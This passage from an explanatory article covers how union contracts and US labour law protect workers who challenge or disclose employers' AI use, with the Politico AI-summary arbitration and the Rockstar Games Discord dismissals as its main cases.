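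The dispute concerned two products. One posted live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other let paying subscribers generate reports of about 500 words that cited journalists' articles. In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract in both cases, according to the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had given no notice, nobody had edited the summaries, and the subscriber reports contained "glaring errors".

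Anyone could see Politico's live summaries, so the union, the PEN Guild, did not need a secret source. The summaries still counted as undisclosed because the contract required Politico to tell the union in advance. Staff could also recognise that the summaries had bypassed the normal publishing system. The union had negotiated the contract itself and so knew its terms, whereas the publishing workers who spoke to WIRED often did not know what authors' contracts promised.

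Enforcing the clause took time. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came 15 months later. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would shut down both tools, NewsGuild reports. An arbitrator can order this kind of remedy because both sides agreed in advance to accept the decision. Readers have no right to arbitration, and the clause does not entitle them to notice. A tool that saved the marketing team an hour a week might not affect anyone's job enough to require notice.

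A union contract can also protect people whom whistleblower laws do not cover. Fortune (2026) reports that an arbitrator ordered the Washington Post to reinstate the columnist Karen Attiah with back pay, because the newspaper had not shown the "good and sufficient cause" that its union contract required for a dismissal. Although the case was not about AI, a journalist dismissed for revealing AI use could rely on the same kind of clause without proving that the disclosure met all the requirements of a whistleblower statute.

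### US workers who act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the US, unionised or not, who act together over pay or working conditions. If five writers at a studio sign a letter objecting that they are losing hours to a chatbot, the studio generally can't punish them for it. A writer acting alone may also be protected if she is speaking for colleagues or trying to organise them, but usually not if her complaint is purely personal. If the studio dismissed protected writers for such actions, the National Labor Relations Board could order it to reinstate them with back pay. The Act doesn't cover independent contractors or supervisors, which excludes freelance writers and probably their producers.

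The protection can extend to public appeals if employees connect them to their working conditions. In a 1953 case, technicians in a labour dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. Game writers who told players only that "this game is AI rubbish" might lose protection in the same way. They would be safer explaining that the studio had cut their hours and given the work to a chatbot. They could also lose protection by lying or revealing genuine trade secrets.

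### The Rockstar dismissals

In October 2025 Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, dismissed 34 employees in Britain and Canada over messages on the chat platform Discord. AI was a very small part of the case, though some reports connect the two. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) ran the Discord server and argues that Rockstar targeted people for organising a union. Rockstar denies this and says it dismissed them for gross misconduct because they had shared confidential information.

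Notebookcheck's *Ex-Rockstar Games worker had concerns over generative AI use* describes a message from February 2025 in which an employee wondered which uses of generative AI the company's lawyers had approved. The message did not identify any AI use or allege that Rockstar had broken a disclosure rule. Other messages contained complaints about the studio, and one mentioned a 32-player mode. TheSixthAxis' *Fired Rockstar employees fail to get interim pay at UK tribunal* (2026) reports an observer's impression that Rockstar had dismissed one person over a handful of messages, including one about AI. This impression does not show that Rockstar dismissed anyone for exposing AI use.

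TechRadar's *New ruling in Rockstar Games legal battle* reports that the server had around 350 members, including former employees, at least one of whom had published articles about Rockstar. This supports the company's concern about leaks, whether or not that concern justified the dismissals. Discussing an unreleased product in a union channel can give the employer a reason, or a pretext, to dismiss the people involved, even though the channel may feel safe to them.

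Each side has won an early ruling in the legal case. In January 2026 an employment tribunal in Glasgow refused to order Rockstar to keep paying the workers until the full hearing, a temporary order that requires a strong early case. In June it let the union continue with claims of blacklisting, as IWGB Game Workers' *Rockstar suffers legal setback as judge rules against studio in union-busting dispute* (2026) reports. Neither ruling decided why Rockstar had dismissed the workers. The full hearing, with 23 claimants, ended on 18 November. The judge set no date for a decision, which was still pending on 23 November, according to Gamereactor's *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union* (2026).

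Rockstar's remaining British staff had meanwhile been voting on whether the company should recognise the union. Recognition would have given them a right to be consulted on how the company introduced AI. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that 75.3% voted against, on a turnout of 93.2%.
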